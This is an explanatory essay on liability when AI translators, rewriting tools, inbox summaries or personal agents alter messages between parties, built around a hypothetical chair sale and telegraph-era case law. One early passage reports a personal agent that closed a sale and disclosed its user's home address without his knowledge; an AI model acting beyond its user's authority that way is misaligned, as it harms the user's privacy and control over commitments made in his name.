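# Who bears the loss when an AI intermediary garbles a message between parties

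## What is an AI intermediary, and how can it garble a message?

An AI intermediary is a computer system that takes a message from one person and delivers it to another in different words. It may translate, tidy up or shorten the message, or write and send the whole message itself. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) adopts Hancock and colleagues' definition of the term, which covers any communication between people in which a program modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. Sometimes the intermediary changes the meaning of the message, and somebody loses money as a result. Courts have had to decide who should bear that kind of loss since merchants began trading by telegram.

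The sender is the person whose message it is, and the receiver is the person meant to get it. The relay carries the message between them and may alter it. A telegraph company was a relay, and so is a human interpreter or an AI system. The provider is the company that makes or operates the AI system. A telegraph company filled both roles, but an AI system is only the relay, because a program has no money and nobody can sue it. Any claim about its errors therefore has to be against a person or a company. A mistransmission is a difference between the message the sender gave the relay and the message the receiver got.

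### Four ways people use AI relays

Translation software is the most familiar AI intermediary. Google's own figures for Google Translate are more than a billion users a month and about a trillion words translated (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). Its live version plays the translation through a listener's headphones in near real time. More than a third of live sessions last over five minutes, and Yao mentions job interviews among the uses. By September 2026, live translation covered more than 70 languages (Kapur, 2026, *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android*).

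Rewriting tools work at the sender's end. In January 2026, starting in the United States, Google began offering Gmail users Help Me Write for free. The tool polishes an email or drafts one from scratch. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* puts Gmail's total users at 3 billion, but that is only an upper limit on how many people use the tool. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to actual use. It puts the weekly users of large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, at over a billion, with help in writing the most common request.

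Inbox summaries are made at the receiver's end, usually without the sender's knowledge. Gmail, for example, places a short summary at the top of a long email thread. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (2026) reported in June that the feature was reaching free accounts around the world. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* explains that receivers can turn the summaries off only by turning off a wider group of "smart features", which includes the writing and proofreading tools. On the same page, Google warns that these features may give inaccurate information and says their suggestions "should not be attributed to Google".

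Personal agents do the most on their own. A chatbot replies when somebody types a prompt. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) explains that an agent runs the same kind of model in a loop, so it can keep taking steps while its user is looking elsewhere. In one keyboard sale, by the seller's account, the agent closed the deal and gave out his home address without his knowledge. The two best-known personal agents are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, promising that it could fill in forms for users and "negotiate on their behalf" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

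Six weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. A quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Setting up an agent is weak evidence of relying on it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and a little over 4 million used it in some way, based on internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch.

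OpenAI released Dots, its always-on AI agents, in September 2026 to subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 tier and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The safeguards OpenAI advertises mostly concern money. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, gives the example of a Dot that spots a price drop and starts a refund request only once the user approves. Subscribers in the United States can approve purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, and Dots will soon have their own email addresses (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). An email accepting a seller's offer can commit a user to as much money as an online purchase can.

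*Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* borrows two measures from Hancock and colleagues for comparing such systems. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, and autonomy is how far it works without the sender's supervision. A spelling checker scores low on both and a negotiating agent high on both. For questions of loss, it also helps to know who could have noticed the error. A sender can read a rewritten draft before it goes out, and a receiver can scroll down from a summary to the original email. With translation, often neither person can check, because the sender cannot read the translation and the receiver cannot read the original. When an agent writes the message, there may be no human reader at the sender's end. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for consumers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents, which could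 remove the human reader at the other end too.

### Kinds of change

The most common ways a message goes wrong are easy to show with everyday business messages.

| Kind of change | What the sender wrote | What the receiver read |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The total is €4,150. | The total is €4,510. |
| Lost negation | We cannot hold this price past Friday. | We can hold this price past Friday. |
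| Lost condition | We will deliver in May if the permit arrives. | We will deliver in May. |
| Invented term | Delivery is in March. | Free delivery is in March. |
| Changed tone | Pay by Friday or we cancel. | It would be lovely to have payment by Friday. |
| Changed certainty | The batch may be ready on the 10th. | The batch will be ready on the 10th. |

Nothing in the right-hand column looks garbled. A language model writes fluent sentences even when they are wrong, so the receiver sees no smudge or nonsense word that would signal an error.

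Real examples tend to involve several changes at once. Abdulhai and colleagues had language models revise essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. One student had concluded that since the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready". The researchers asked a version of Anthropic's Claude to correct only the grammar, but they also gave it an expert's comments on the draft, which may have led it to change more. The revision said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which counts against the student's conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and said America was unready only "until we can implement them efficiently", a condition the student never wrote. In another student's essay, a different model changed the tone by replacing a remark about *Back to the Future* with a bland phrase about futuristic fiction. That is harmless in an essay, but the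 receiver of a demand for payment relies on its tone to know that the sender is serious.

Shifts in certainty are perhaps the hardest errors to spot, because the facts in the sentence stay the same. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology report that mentioned a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation, among others, for a finding on a chest X-ray. A small open model, asked to paraphrase, attributed the finding to the disease outright. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might begin treating a patient for something the radiologist had only suggested. Most of the models in the study raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it.

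Many changes are harmless, such as writing "one thousand" for "1,000" or leaving out what a decent summary would omit. The changes that matter for liability are material ones, meaning those that could alter what a reasonable receiver does. Whether a change is material depends as much on how the message is used as on its wording. A summary that omits a delivery date is fine for someone catching up on office news but dangerous for someone about to book a lorry.

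### A thousand chairs

Suppose a furniture seller in Lisbon writes to a buyer in Leeds, in Portuguese, offering 1,000 chairs at €21 each, "subject to stock". An AI system translates the message into English but gives the price as €20 and leaves out the reservation about stock. The buyer accepts and spends €150 on transport. Such chairs sell for €21 on the open market, so the buyer thinks it has a modest bargain and the seller thinks it has an ordinary sale. When the invoice arrives, it is €1,000 more than the buyer expected, or €1 more per chair.

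These facts don't establish who chose the AI intermediary, which under some rules settles the whole case. The seller might have run its Portuguese text through a translator before sending it, or the buyer's email program might have translated it on arrival. Either party could also have left the exchange to a personal agent such as Muse or Dots. Muse reached the UK on 24 November 2026 (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*), and Dots became available in both countries a week later.

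At a market price of €21, the missing reservation matters little compared with the wrong price, because a seller that has run out can buy chairs at €21, deliver them at €20, and lose only €1 on each. But suppose the seller has 600 chairs in its warehouse and the market price rises to €25 before delivery. With the reservation intact, it would not have to find the other 400. Without it, the seller must buy them at €25 and sell them at €20, losing €2,000 on those chairs alone. The loss from a missing condition therefore depends on what happens after the message goes out, whereas the loss from a wrong price is fixed that day.

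### Two disputes in one case

The chairs lead to two disputes. In the first, the seller and the buyer disagree about whether they have a contract and, if so, on which wording. In the second, whichever of them bears the loss may have a dispute with the relay or the provider behind it. A court cannot decide what the provider owes until it knows who lost what, and that depends on the outcome of the first dispute. People often confuse the two by asking whether "the AI company is liable".

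Between the seller and the buyer, the starting point is offer and acceptance. An offer is a proposal definite enough that a plain "yes" completes the deal. Acceptance is that "yes", and it has to match the offer. The seller offered chairs at €21 with a reservation, but the buyer said yes to chairs at €20 without one. If each side's own text counts, they never agreed.

Courts usually read words objectively, giving them the meaning that a reasonable person in the receiver's position would have given them. A trader who meant €21 but typed €20 will generally be held to €20. But a receiver who knew of the mistake, or plainly should have, cannot take advantage of it. An offer of €2 a chair should make any buyer suspicious, while an offer of €20 when the market price is €21 looks like a discount to clear stock.

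So the objective reading seems to favour the buyer, but only if the English words count as the seller's, and the seller never typed "€20". Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating an act or a message as that of a particular person, and the dispute depends largely on it. The buyer can argue that it had only the English text to go on and that the seller could have checked the translation or hired a translator. The seller can answer that nobody should owe money on a sentence they neither wrote nor approved, and this answer is stronger if the buyer's own software did the translating.

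A party held to its words may still be able to cancel the contract's legal effect because of a mistake, which is called avoidance. In law, a mistake is a false belief about the facts or the terms at the time of contracting, and only some mistakes allow avoidance. Legal systems differ considerably in how readily they permit it and in whether the party that avoids the contract must pay for the harm it caused.

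That leaves three possible results.

| Result | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A contract at €20 | Receives €20,000 for chairs worth €21,000 | Gets its bargain |
| A contract at €21 | Receives the market price | Pays €1,000 more than it expected |
| No contract | Keeps the chairs and can sell them at €21 | Has wasted €150 on transport |

These figures reflect two measures of loss. Expectation loss is what a party loses by not getting the bargain it was promised. If there is a contract at €20 each and the seller refuses to deliver, the buyer must pay €21,000 elsewhere for what should have cost €20,000, so its expectation loss is €1,000. Reliance loss is what a party spent or gave up because it believed the message, here the €150. The buyer cannot add the two together, because it would have had to pay for transport even if it had got the chairs at €20. The wrong digit therefore puts €1,000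 at stake in a legal system that protects expectations and €150 in one that protects only reliance.

If the seller used the translator and has to deliver at €20, its contract with the provider is the terms of service it clicked through, and what it can recover from the provider depends heavily on what those terms promise and exclude. If the seller chose the translator but the buyer loses money, the buyer probably never dealt with the provider. It would have to rely on negligence, the rule that a person who fails to take reasonable care, where the law requires it, must pay for the resulting harm. Courts are wary of negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage. A wrong translation also does not by itself prove carelessness, since even a thoroughly tested system can occasionally turn €21 into €20.

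## Was the sender bound by a garbled telegram?

Courts faced the same problem with telegrams long before AI. A merchant wrote a message on a form, one operator sent it in code, and another wrote out what arrived. The sender and receiver couldn't compare the form with the delivered copy, so neither could spot a wrong word. *The Law of Telegraphs and Telegrams*, an article in the American Law Register for February 1865, predicted "large opportunities for differences of opinion among judges", because older cases offered only remote analogies. American judges still disagreed sixty years later.

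### Ten cents on a thousand laths

Maine's highest court decided *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* in 1887. Ayer, a lumber dealer in Bangor, had wired a customer in Philadelphia: "Will sell 800M. laths, delivered at your wharf, two ten net cash." M was trade shorthand for a thousand, so he was offering 800,000 laths (thin strips of wood used under plaster) at $2.10 a thousand. The telegraph company dropped the word "ten". The customer wired back at once to accept, and insisted on $2.00 after their letters exposed the error. About two weeks after learning of the mistake, Ayer shipped the laths at that price and sued the company for the difference.

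Ayer had to argue that he was bound by a price he had never offered, since otherwise he had given the buyer a discount he didn't owe, while the telegraph company had to argue that its own mistake had not bound him. The buyer, who had gained from the error, was not in court. Most of the leading American cases were also between a sender and a telegraph company, so the judges who decided what senders owed receivers seldom heard from a receiver.

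After striking down a clause on the form that capped the company's liability, Justice Emery had to decide which of two innocent parties, the sender or the receiver, should bear the loss. Holding the seller to a price he never named would be hard on him, but releasing him would be just as hard on a buyer who had perhaps already resold the goods on the strength of the telegram. Emery chose the seller because whoever makes the first proposal can pick among many ways of sending it and of getting the answer, while the receiver can choose only how to reply. He added that so many deals now rested on telegrams as received that business would slow badly if nobody could safely act on one.

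From this he drew the choice-of-means rule. As between sender and receiver, the party who selects the telegraph bears the loss from its errors. Ayer was therefore bound by a contract at $2.00, and the company owed him the difference between that and the market price, which was ten cents on each thousand laths, or $80, plus interest. The error took just under 5% off the price, the same proportion as in the chair sale.

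Emery limited the rule to innocent receivers. If anything in the message, the circumstances or the parties' earlier dealings pointed to a probable error, the receiver might have to investigate before acting. Emery also excluded forged telegrams from the rule, because the supposed sender of a forgery had not used the telegraph.

Emery admitted that the authorities were few and somewhat conflicting. One was Chief Justice Redfield's opinion in *Durkee v. Vermont Central Railroad* (1856), a case about a broker's commission on a $100,000 loan. The court discussed telegrams only because it had to decide which copy of one a party should produce as evidence. Redfield reasoned that when people negotiate entirely by wire, the first message takes effect only in the form in which it arrives, unless the receiver was to take the risk of transmission. Emery found closer support in a Georgia case, *Western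 Union v. Shotter* (1883), in which a seller offered turpentine at 64 cents and the buyer read 60.

### No contract at all

English judges had already reached the opposite conclusion. In *Henkel v. Pape* (1870), a buyer wired for three rifles, a telegraph clerk changed "three" to "the", and the seller took the order to be for fifty. The seller sued the buyer directly, so the court, unusually, heard from both the sender and the recipient. It found no contract for fifty rifles. The judgment treats the post office, which ran the telegraph, as having authority to pass on only the sender's own words. Judge Phillips quotes it at length in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Cowin & Co.* (1927).

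The leading American decision on this side is the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Pepper v. W.U. Tel. Co.* (1889). A Memphis dealer quoted $6.60 per hundred pounds for a carload of rib meat, but the telegram that reached the broker in Birmingham, Alabama, gave the price as $6.30. The court first reasoned that there was no meeting of minds, because the dealer had offered at $6.60 and the broker had accepted at $6.30. The remaining argument for binding the dealer was that the telegraph company was his agent, so its mistake counted as his.

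The court rejected this too. It classed the company as an independent contractor, a business that does a job by its own methods and is liable for its own faults. The company had to accept everybody's messages, and the state had given it the power to take land for its lines. Senders had no control over its operators or equipment. The receiver knew he was reading the company's copy, which bound the sender only if it was "a faithful reproduction" of the original. If it wasn't, and he lost money by acting on it, he could sue the company himself.

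Idaho followed in a dispute over 84 steers. The sellers had agreed on $3.95 per hundred pounds with the buyer's agent, then wired the buyer in Denver to ask whether it would honour a draft at that price. The telegram arrived saying $3.25. In *Strong v. Western Union Telegraph Co.*, Chief Justice Sullivan (1910) first held that the buyer did not have to pay more than the price it had accepted. On rehearing, Justice Ailshie concluded that there had been no agreement on price. He added that even if the telegraph company were the sellers' agent, its authority would cover only the exact message they had handed in, and that everyone who receives a telegram knows this.

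The two North Carolina decisions show how the rule works when the sender accepts the mistake. In the earlier one, a cotton-oil company offered a dealer $20 a ton for cotton seed, but the offer reached him as $22. By the time the company discovered the error the next day, he had bought or contracted for four carloads. The company paid him at $22 anyway and sued the telegraph company for the extra $220.34. Judge Hoke (1916), in *Mount Gilead Cotton Oil Company v. Western Union Telegraph Company*, held that the buyer could have refused the seed, so the extra payment was its own doing and it recovered just 41 cents.

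In the later case, J. C. Leigh wired his New York brokers, "If Government report fifty-six or under buy two hundred bales December". He wanted the cotton only if a crop report due that day put the crop at 56% of normal or less. The operator left out the first three words, so the brokers took 56 to be a price limit of 22.56 cents a pound and bought at 22.50. The report came out at 57.2, so Leigh's condition was not met. When he learned what had happened, he told the brokers to close the position, which cost him $904.36 with commission and tax. In *J. C. Leigh v. Western Union Telegraph Company*, Judge Connor (1925) ruled that the purchase had not bound Leigh when the brokers made it, but that he had adopted it by ordering the sale, and would have kept the profit if cotton had risen.

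That is harsh on Leigh, whose brokers sold as soon as the exchange reopened after a long weekend. This looks at least as much like limiting a loss as speculating. Connor also thought it made no difference whether he applied the English rule or the American one. That is hard to follow, because under Emery's rule the brokers' purchase would have bound Leigh from the start, leaving him nothing to adopt.

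### How divided the courts were

In *Cowin*, Cowin & Co. bid $29,100 to supply steel reinforcing bars for a school in Duluth, Minnesota, but the telegram that reached the construction company read $25,100. The construction company used that figure in its own bid for the school and won the job the next day. Cowin's written confirmation arrived by post a day later. The two firms settled on $25,600, which was $2,009.46 less than the job cost Cowin, and the trial court ordered Western Union to pay the difference. Phillips and the federal appeals court reversed because Cowin had owed the construction company nothing on a bid it never made, and so had taken the loss voluntarily.

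Phillips found "an irreconcilable conflict in the authorities". By his account, the early American courts had held the sender to the garbled text, and the newer ones were moving towards the English rule. Nobody could reliably count the courts on each side. Textbook writers had long described the sender's liability as the majority view, but an annotation that Phillips quotes objected that many of the cases they cited had called the telegraph company the sender's agent for some other purpose. One treatise, by Jones, is cited on both sides. In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Chihuahua Exchange*, a Texas case, Judge Higgins (1918) cites it to show that the prevailing view places the loss on the sender. Connor takes from it a list of states that followed the English rule in some form, but the list includes Georgia, whose supreme court had twice held sellers to the garbled price.

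A 1908 Pennsylvania opinion, *Joynes v. Postal Telegraph Cable Co.*, supports both sides. A New Orleans firm wired a price of $2.90 a barrel for potatoes, which arrived as $2.20. The buyer ordered, learned of the error within about a day and still took the potatoes at $2.90. His local market then fell, and he sued the telegraph company for the difference of 70 cents a barrel. Judge Henderson ruled against him because neither party had agreed to the other's price. Yet Henderson also approved the choice-of-means rule, under which the New Orleans firm would have been bound to sell at $2.20. Phillips counts the case on the no-contract side.

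On either view, the telegraph company was meant to pay. If the garbled text bound the sender, the receiver kept the bargain and the sender sued the company; otherwise, the receiver sued the company for whatever the false message had cost. The judges disagreed over which of the two innocent parties had to sue and bear the loss if the suit failed.

### Does choosing the telegraph mean accepting its errors?

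Emery's argument that the sender chose the telegraph is the weaker half of his opinion. He said that a proposer could pick among many means of communication, and a few lines later that the telegraph was now so widely used that no other rule would be practicable. But if a whole trade runs on telegrams, a seller has no real choice about using them. The Tennessee Supreme Court made this point, observing that people had no other fast way to communicate. Hoke attacked the rule directly, arguing that neither party controls the telegraph company, both know that it makes mistakes, and either can have the message repeated. To repeat a message, the company wired it back to the sending office for comparison, usually for an extra half of the regular rate.

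Hoke was right about control, but only the sender knows what the message should say, and so can send a second copy by another route without waiting for a reason to doubt the first. Cowin did this, though the posted copy arrived a day too late. In a large deal, it seems fair to hold the lack of this precaution against the sender. But that reasoning depends on the sender's lack of care, and Emery's rule applied to careful senders as well.

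His argument about commerce is better, but it only supports protecting receivers who have acted on the message. Nothing in the opinion shows that the Philadelphia buyer had resold the laths or spent any money before the letters exposed the error, yet it still got its discount. The construction company in Duluth had relied on a false steel price to win a school contract, and under Phillips's ruling it had no contract for the steel at any price. Making the sender cover only the receiver's reliance loss, as some modern civil codes do, would have been a better result in both cases. The American judges mostly either enforced the contract in full or held that there was none.

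The judges who found no contract also had a weak argument. If a contract required a meeting of minds, a trader who mistyped his own price should escape too, and generally he doesn't. The telegraph cases differ only because someone else made the mistake, so the argument depends on the company being independent of the sender. The Tennessee court accepted that a person who sends a spoken offer by private messenger is responsible for the messenger's mistakes. Its reasoning about the company's independence fits a regulated carrier with a duty to serve everyone, but it fits a translation program less well, because a seller can compare several programs and test them before using one.

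The choice-of-means rule is hardest to defend when the sender made no offer. In *Western Union Tel Co. v. Danches* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 1936), a Cleveland poultry dealer wired his supplier, "Will know on turkeys tomorrow. Must buy cheaper." The supplier received "Will now buy turkeys and will buy chickens" and bought $1,096.14 worth of turkeys. The court found no contract. If choosing the telegraph were enough to bind the sender, the dealer would have had to take the turkeys even though he had put off his decision and asked for lower prices.

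Another difficulty arises when the receiver used the telegraph first. A Massachusetts lumber buyer wired a Georgia mill, "Can you say twenty dollars for five cars number one, reply?" The mill answered that it would "make price twenty fifty", meaning $20.50 per thousand feet. The buyer received "twenty five" and read it as a yes to both parts of his question, twenty dollars and five cars. If the party who invites the use of the telegraph takes its risks, this buyer should have lost, and Redfield had allowed for that result in 1856. But Justice Cobb (1902), in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Flint River Lumber Co.*, held the mill to $20. He thought the *Shotter* decision required it, though he admitted that he doubted that decision on both principle and authority.

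Georgia's rule made the sender answerable for the telegraph company no matter who had wired first, so it did not depend on who chose the telegraph. In the Texas case the earlier correspondence had gone by letter, and the sender switched to the telegraph. Higgins could therefore easily follow Emery, but he declined to lay down a general rule. Emery also did not explain what should happen if the receiver had chosen the means. The lumber buyer might then have had to pay $20.50, or he might have had no contract, and the difference would matter a good deal to a buyer with customers waiting.

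### What should have made a receiver suspicious

Receivers had no duty to check a telegram unless something looked wrong. In *Tyler, Ullman & Co. v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1871), the Illinois court held that a receiver did not have to wire back to confirm a telegram, because the company's job was to send it correctly the first time.

The clearest example is a California case, *Germain Fruit*, which Ailshie describes in *Strong*. A seller quoted Riverside oranges at $2.60 a box, but the telegram read $1.60, and the trial court found that the buyer knew both the market price and the mistake. The seller could have collected the full market price from the buyer, so it could not let him keep the benefit of the error and recover the loss from the telegraph company. Holcomb dissented in *Bentley v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* because he wanted similar treatment for a buyer who at least "had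 every reason to believe" the price was wrong.

The garbled telegram priced the oranges 38% too low. In the Texas case, the error cut a currency dealer's quotation for Mexican money from $2.75 to $2.05, about a quarter, and Higgins found that the receiver had acted in good faith. The Idaho cattle were priced 18% too low and the Duluth steel 14%, and neither court faulted the buyer for failing to notice. These figures don't establish a threshold, since *Germain Fruit* turned on what the buyer actually knew, but they suggest that judges tolerated some very large discounts.

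Context mattered as much as size. Cobb cited an earlier Georgia ruling that the receiver of an ambiguous telegram should have it repeated before acting. He excused the lumber buyer because "twenty" and "five" echoed the buyer's own question, and because both sides knew that lumber was selling for nowhere near $25. Leigh's brokers showed his telegram to several colleagues, who all read it as the brokers had. A duty to inquire helps when a message looks wrong, but it does little when the error makes good sense, as a language model's errors usually do.

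### Honouring the garbled offer

Under the no-contract rule, a sender who learned of the error and paid anyway usually lost the claim against the company. This happened to Cowin, the cotton-oil company and the Cleveland poultry dealer, who was $552.84 out of pocket. But merchants have reasons to pay, because they expect to deal with the same customers again, and a customer who has acted on a telegram will think poorly of a supplier who disowns it.

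In *Shotter*, Chief Justice Jackson of Georgia called it debatable whether the telegraph company was the sender's agent. But he reasoned that a merchant who refused to settle on the terms delivered "would lose business and credit", so one who settled in good faith should recover from the company "whether absolutely bound by his contract or not". Phillips and Cobb both quote this passage, and Phillips complained that the opinion rested on no definite principle of law.

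The Idaho court applied the principle that anyone injured by another's fault must take reasonable steps to limit the loss, and can then recover what remains. By the time the cattle sellers heard of the mistake, they had shipped the steers to Denver, where the buyer might already have sold or butchered them. Ailshie saw that letting the buyer keep them at $3.25 might cost less than fetching them back, and left a jury to decide whether the sellers had acted prudently. If they had, the telegraph company would owe them the difference between the steers' market value on the day of the telegram and the price they got. Hoke allowed that a sender who had received and disposed of the goods before learning of the error might have a similar claim.

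Ailshie's version counts freight, resale and the chance of finding the goods at all, which a jury can put figures on. Jackson's also counts goodwill, which is just as real but easy for a merchant to claim and hard for the company to disprove. Jackson's version would have helped Ayer, who still had his laths for about two weeks after he knew of the mistake and would have struggled to show that shipping them was the cheaper course. Under it, he could have recovered his $80 without a ruling that the buyer could have forced him to ship.

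## What could the loser recover from the telegraph company?

The telegraph company usually limited its liability in the small print on its message form, although the judges who disagreed about garbled telegrams mostly assumed that it would pay in the end. The company advised senders to pay an extra half-rate to have the message wired back for comparison. If the sender did not, a clause limited the company's liability to the price of the telegram, even when its staff had been careless.

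### Twenty thousand dollars for one letter

The leading case on the clause is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1894). Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, wired his buying agent in Kansas in a private code. The telegram began "Despot am exceedingly busy bay all kinds quo". Primrose was reporting his own purchases, since "bay" meant "I have bought" and "quo" meant 500,000 pounds. Somewhere in Kansas "bay" became "buy", which differs by one dot in the telegraph alphabet. The agent, who had stopped at 50,000 pounds to await orders, bought about 300,000 more, and Primrose lost over $20,000 settling with the sellers.

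Primrose had paid $1.15 and had not ordered a repeat. The trial judge ruled that he could recover at most $1.15, and he got nothing because he had not asked for that amount. The Supreme Court agreed, with two justices dissenting.

The terms on the back of the form offered three levels of protection, shown below for a $1.15 telegram from Philadelphia to Kansas.

| Service | Price | Most the company would pay for an error |
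|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated | $1.15 | $1.15 |
| Repeated | $1.73 | $86.25 |
| Repeated and insured for $20,000 | $401.73 | $20,000 |

The middle limit was fifty times the fee, and insurance for distances over 1,000 miles cost 2% of the sum insured. Another clause excluded liability for errors in coded messages, so on a strict reading even paying the repeated rate would have given Primrose no claim.

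Justice Gray argued mainly that a telegraph company can't judge the value of what it carries. A railway can see a crate and ask what it is worth, but a message has no value of its own, and only the sender knows how much depends on it. The company could therefore charge one price for messages sent at the sender's risk and a higher price for messages sent at its own risk. Gray thought this no harsher than an earlier ruling that a railway owed at most $200 for a dead racehorse worth $15,000, because the owner had accepted the lower valuation in return for the freight rate.

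He also showed that repeating the message would have caught the error. The office at Brookville, Kansas, had kept a copy reading "bay", and the next office along the line had one reading "buy". The agent also had another warning, because a second error had changed the opening word so that the telegram of 16 June acknowledged a message dated 17 June.

### Paying extra for ordinary care

The Illinois Supreme Court had refused to enforce a similar clause in 1871. In *Tyler, Ullman & Co. v. Western Union Telegraph Co.*, a Chicago firm wired New York to sell 100 shares in Western Union itself, and the telegram that arrived read 1,000. Buying back the extra 900 shares in a rising market cost the firm $729.77. At the earlier trial, the judge had told the jury that the clause was binding, and the jury had awarded $2.60, the price of the telegram with interest.

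Justice Breese reversed the judgment and called the clause "a sham and a delusion". A binding contract requires each side to give something, and he could not see what the company had given. The law already required it to send messages carefully for the ordinary fee, so it was charging another 50% for "assuring the faithfulness of their own conduct". The firm had not freely agreed either, because no other means of communication was fast enough.

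Emery took the same view in Ayer's case, although Ayer had known about the clause. He considered telegraph companies public servants that, like passenger railways, should not be able to contract out of working carefully. Once a company had taken the message and the money, it should do everything needed to send the message correctly, including repeating it. Neither judge made the company an insurer, so it would still not be liable for an error caused by a thunderstorm.

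Federal judges disagreed about the clause before 1894. In *Abraham and Others v. Western Union Tel. Co.* (Circuit Court, Oregon, 1885), a grain dealer wired his partners, "Don't sell any wheat; hold a few days." They received "all" in place of "any" and sold 9,000 bushels, shortly before what they said was a sharp rise in price. Judge Deady held that the clause did not protect the company if it had been negligent.

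Gray answered Breese that the ordinary rate paid only for carrying a message at the sender's risk, and that the higher rate was the price of the company's liability. This is a good answer if a company may define its basic service as it likes, but not if the law requires a public service to take care at a reasonable price, because the company can't avoid that duty by calling care an extra. Gray accepted that telegraph companies could not exempt themselves entirely from liability for negligence. He thought this clause did not do so because the sender could pay for more protection, yet a sender who paid the extra half still faced a low limit on what he could recover.

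Gray claimed "the great preponderance of authority" for his view, but Judge Tolman, dissenting in Washington State in 1919, claimed "the great weight of authority" for the opposite one. Tolman's best point was that refunding the fee for a message the company failed to send correctly does not compensate the customer for anything. Michigan's highest court had approved the clause, but in 1893 the legislature made companies liable for negligent errors in "any repeated or non-repeated message". That provision was still in the Michigan Compiled Laws in 2025.

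Some state courts took the idea of the telegraph company as a public servant much further and allowed damages for mental anguish, though the common law did not ordinarily compensate grief on its own. *Telegraph Torts*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes more than 800 claims for mental anguish over late telegrams about a relative's illness or death. By 1924 eleven states allowed such claims.

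### Proving carelessness

A sender who got past the clause still had to establish fault. Usually the sender could prove only that the message had changed, because the company controlled the equipment, the operators and the office copies. Breese and Emery therefore presumed carelessness from the error itself and left the company to explain the error. In Ayer's case the company offered no evidence, so it lost on that point.

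The rule was very different in *White, Washer & King v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1882), a case in the Circuit Court for Kansas. A firm of grain dealers wired its St. Louis brokers to sell "fifteen July wheat", meaning 15,000 bushels. The brokers received "fifty", and the mistake cost $943.05 on a 50-cent telegram. Judge Foster told the jury that the firm had to prove gross negligence, which he defined as the carelessness of a habitually careless person. The company's own witnesses testified that only gross carelessness would produce such an error when the line was in order. But the St. Louis operator remembered some trouble on the line, so the firm could lose if the weather had caused the error.

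In a note printed with the case, the legal writer John D. Lawson criticised this low standard and listed many more courts that put the burden on the company. Their rule is fairer because only the company is likely to be able to explain the error. *Primrose* shows how hard the other rule was to satisfy. The wool dealer produced evidence that the day was bright and clear in Kansas, and he traced the error to a single stretch of line. The operators at both ends swore that they had copied the message exactly. Gray concluded that any negligence was only ordinary, which the clause covered.

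### Losses the operator could not foresee

Even a sender who proved negligence might recover only the fee. *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, limits damages for breach of contract to losses that follow from the breach in the usual course of things, or that both parties, when they made the contract, would reasonably have expected as a probable result of breaking it. Gray used this rule as a separate ground for ruling against Primrose, because nobody at the telegraph company could tell what his coded message was about.

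Coded messages failed this test almost automatically. The report of *McColl v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (Superior Court of New York City, 1878) includes a lawyer's list of such rulings. In one, a Wisconsin customer handed in the message "Arch Earlier, Henry Augusta", code for an order for 250 railway shares, and told the office it needed prompt attention. The company never sent it. The court found gross negligence but awarded only the price of the telegram.

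Senders who used plain English could also fail to recover their losses. McColl, a shipping broker, lost a 5% commission when his telegram went out several days late, and the court cut his award to $2.05 because nothing in the text showed its importance. A Minnesota buyer wired that he would take "two hundred extra mess, price named". He meant barrels of pork, and the delay cost him $250, but the judge thought the company could not have guessed the goods, the quantity or the price.

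Some of these decisions are hard to reconcile. Maryland's highest court overturned an award for failure to deliver the message "Sell fifty gold", which brokers understood as $50,000 of gold, because nobody had shown that the company's agents understood it too. Breese thought that "Sell one hundred Western Union" disclosed enough. Lawson's answer was to presume that telegraph staff knew merchants' ordinary shorthand, which seems right for a company that handled such messages all day.

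The rule gives senders a reason to disclose what is at stake, so that the company can take more care or charge more. But as Gray recognised, a trader often can't explain a message without giving away his plans. And telling a clerk that a telegram mattered did little good unless the clerk could act on it. The Wisconsin customer told the clerk, and the company still failed to send his order.

The defence of ignorance is weaker for an AI translator, which has to process the meaning of a message to translate it. The Portuguese offer in the chair sale states the quantity and price, but not what chairs will cost by the delivery date, so a provider could still plead ignorance of losses from a later rise in the market.

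### Could the receiver sue?

The receiver had paid the company nothing and signed no form. According to Lawson, English courts gave receivers no claim because the company owed its duty only to the sender, under their contract. American courts generally let receivers sue. Some treated the company as the agent of both parties, while others reasoned that anyone who carelessly delivers a false message should be liable for the harm, with or without a contract. In the leading case, a Philadelphia florist received an order for "two hundred bouquets" instead of "two hand bouquets" and recovered his loss from the company.

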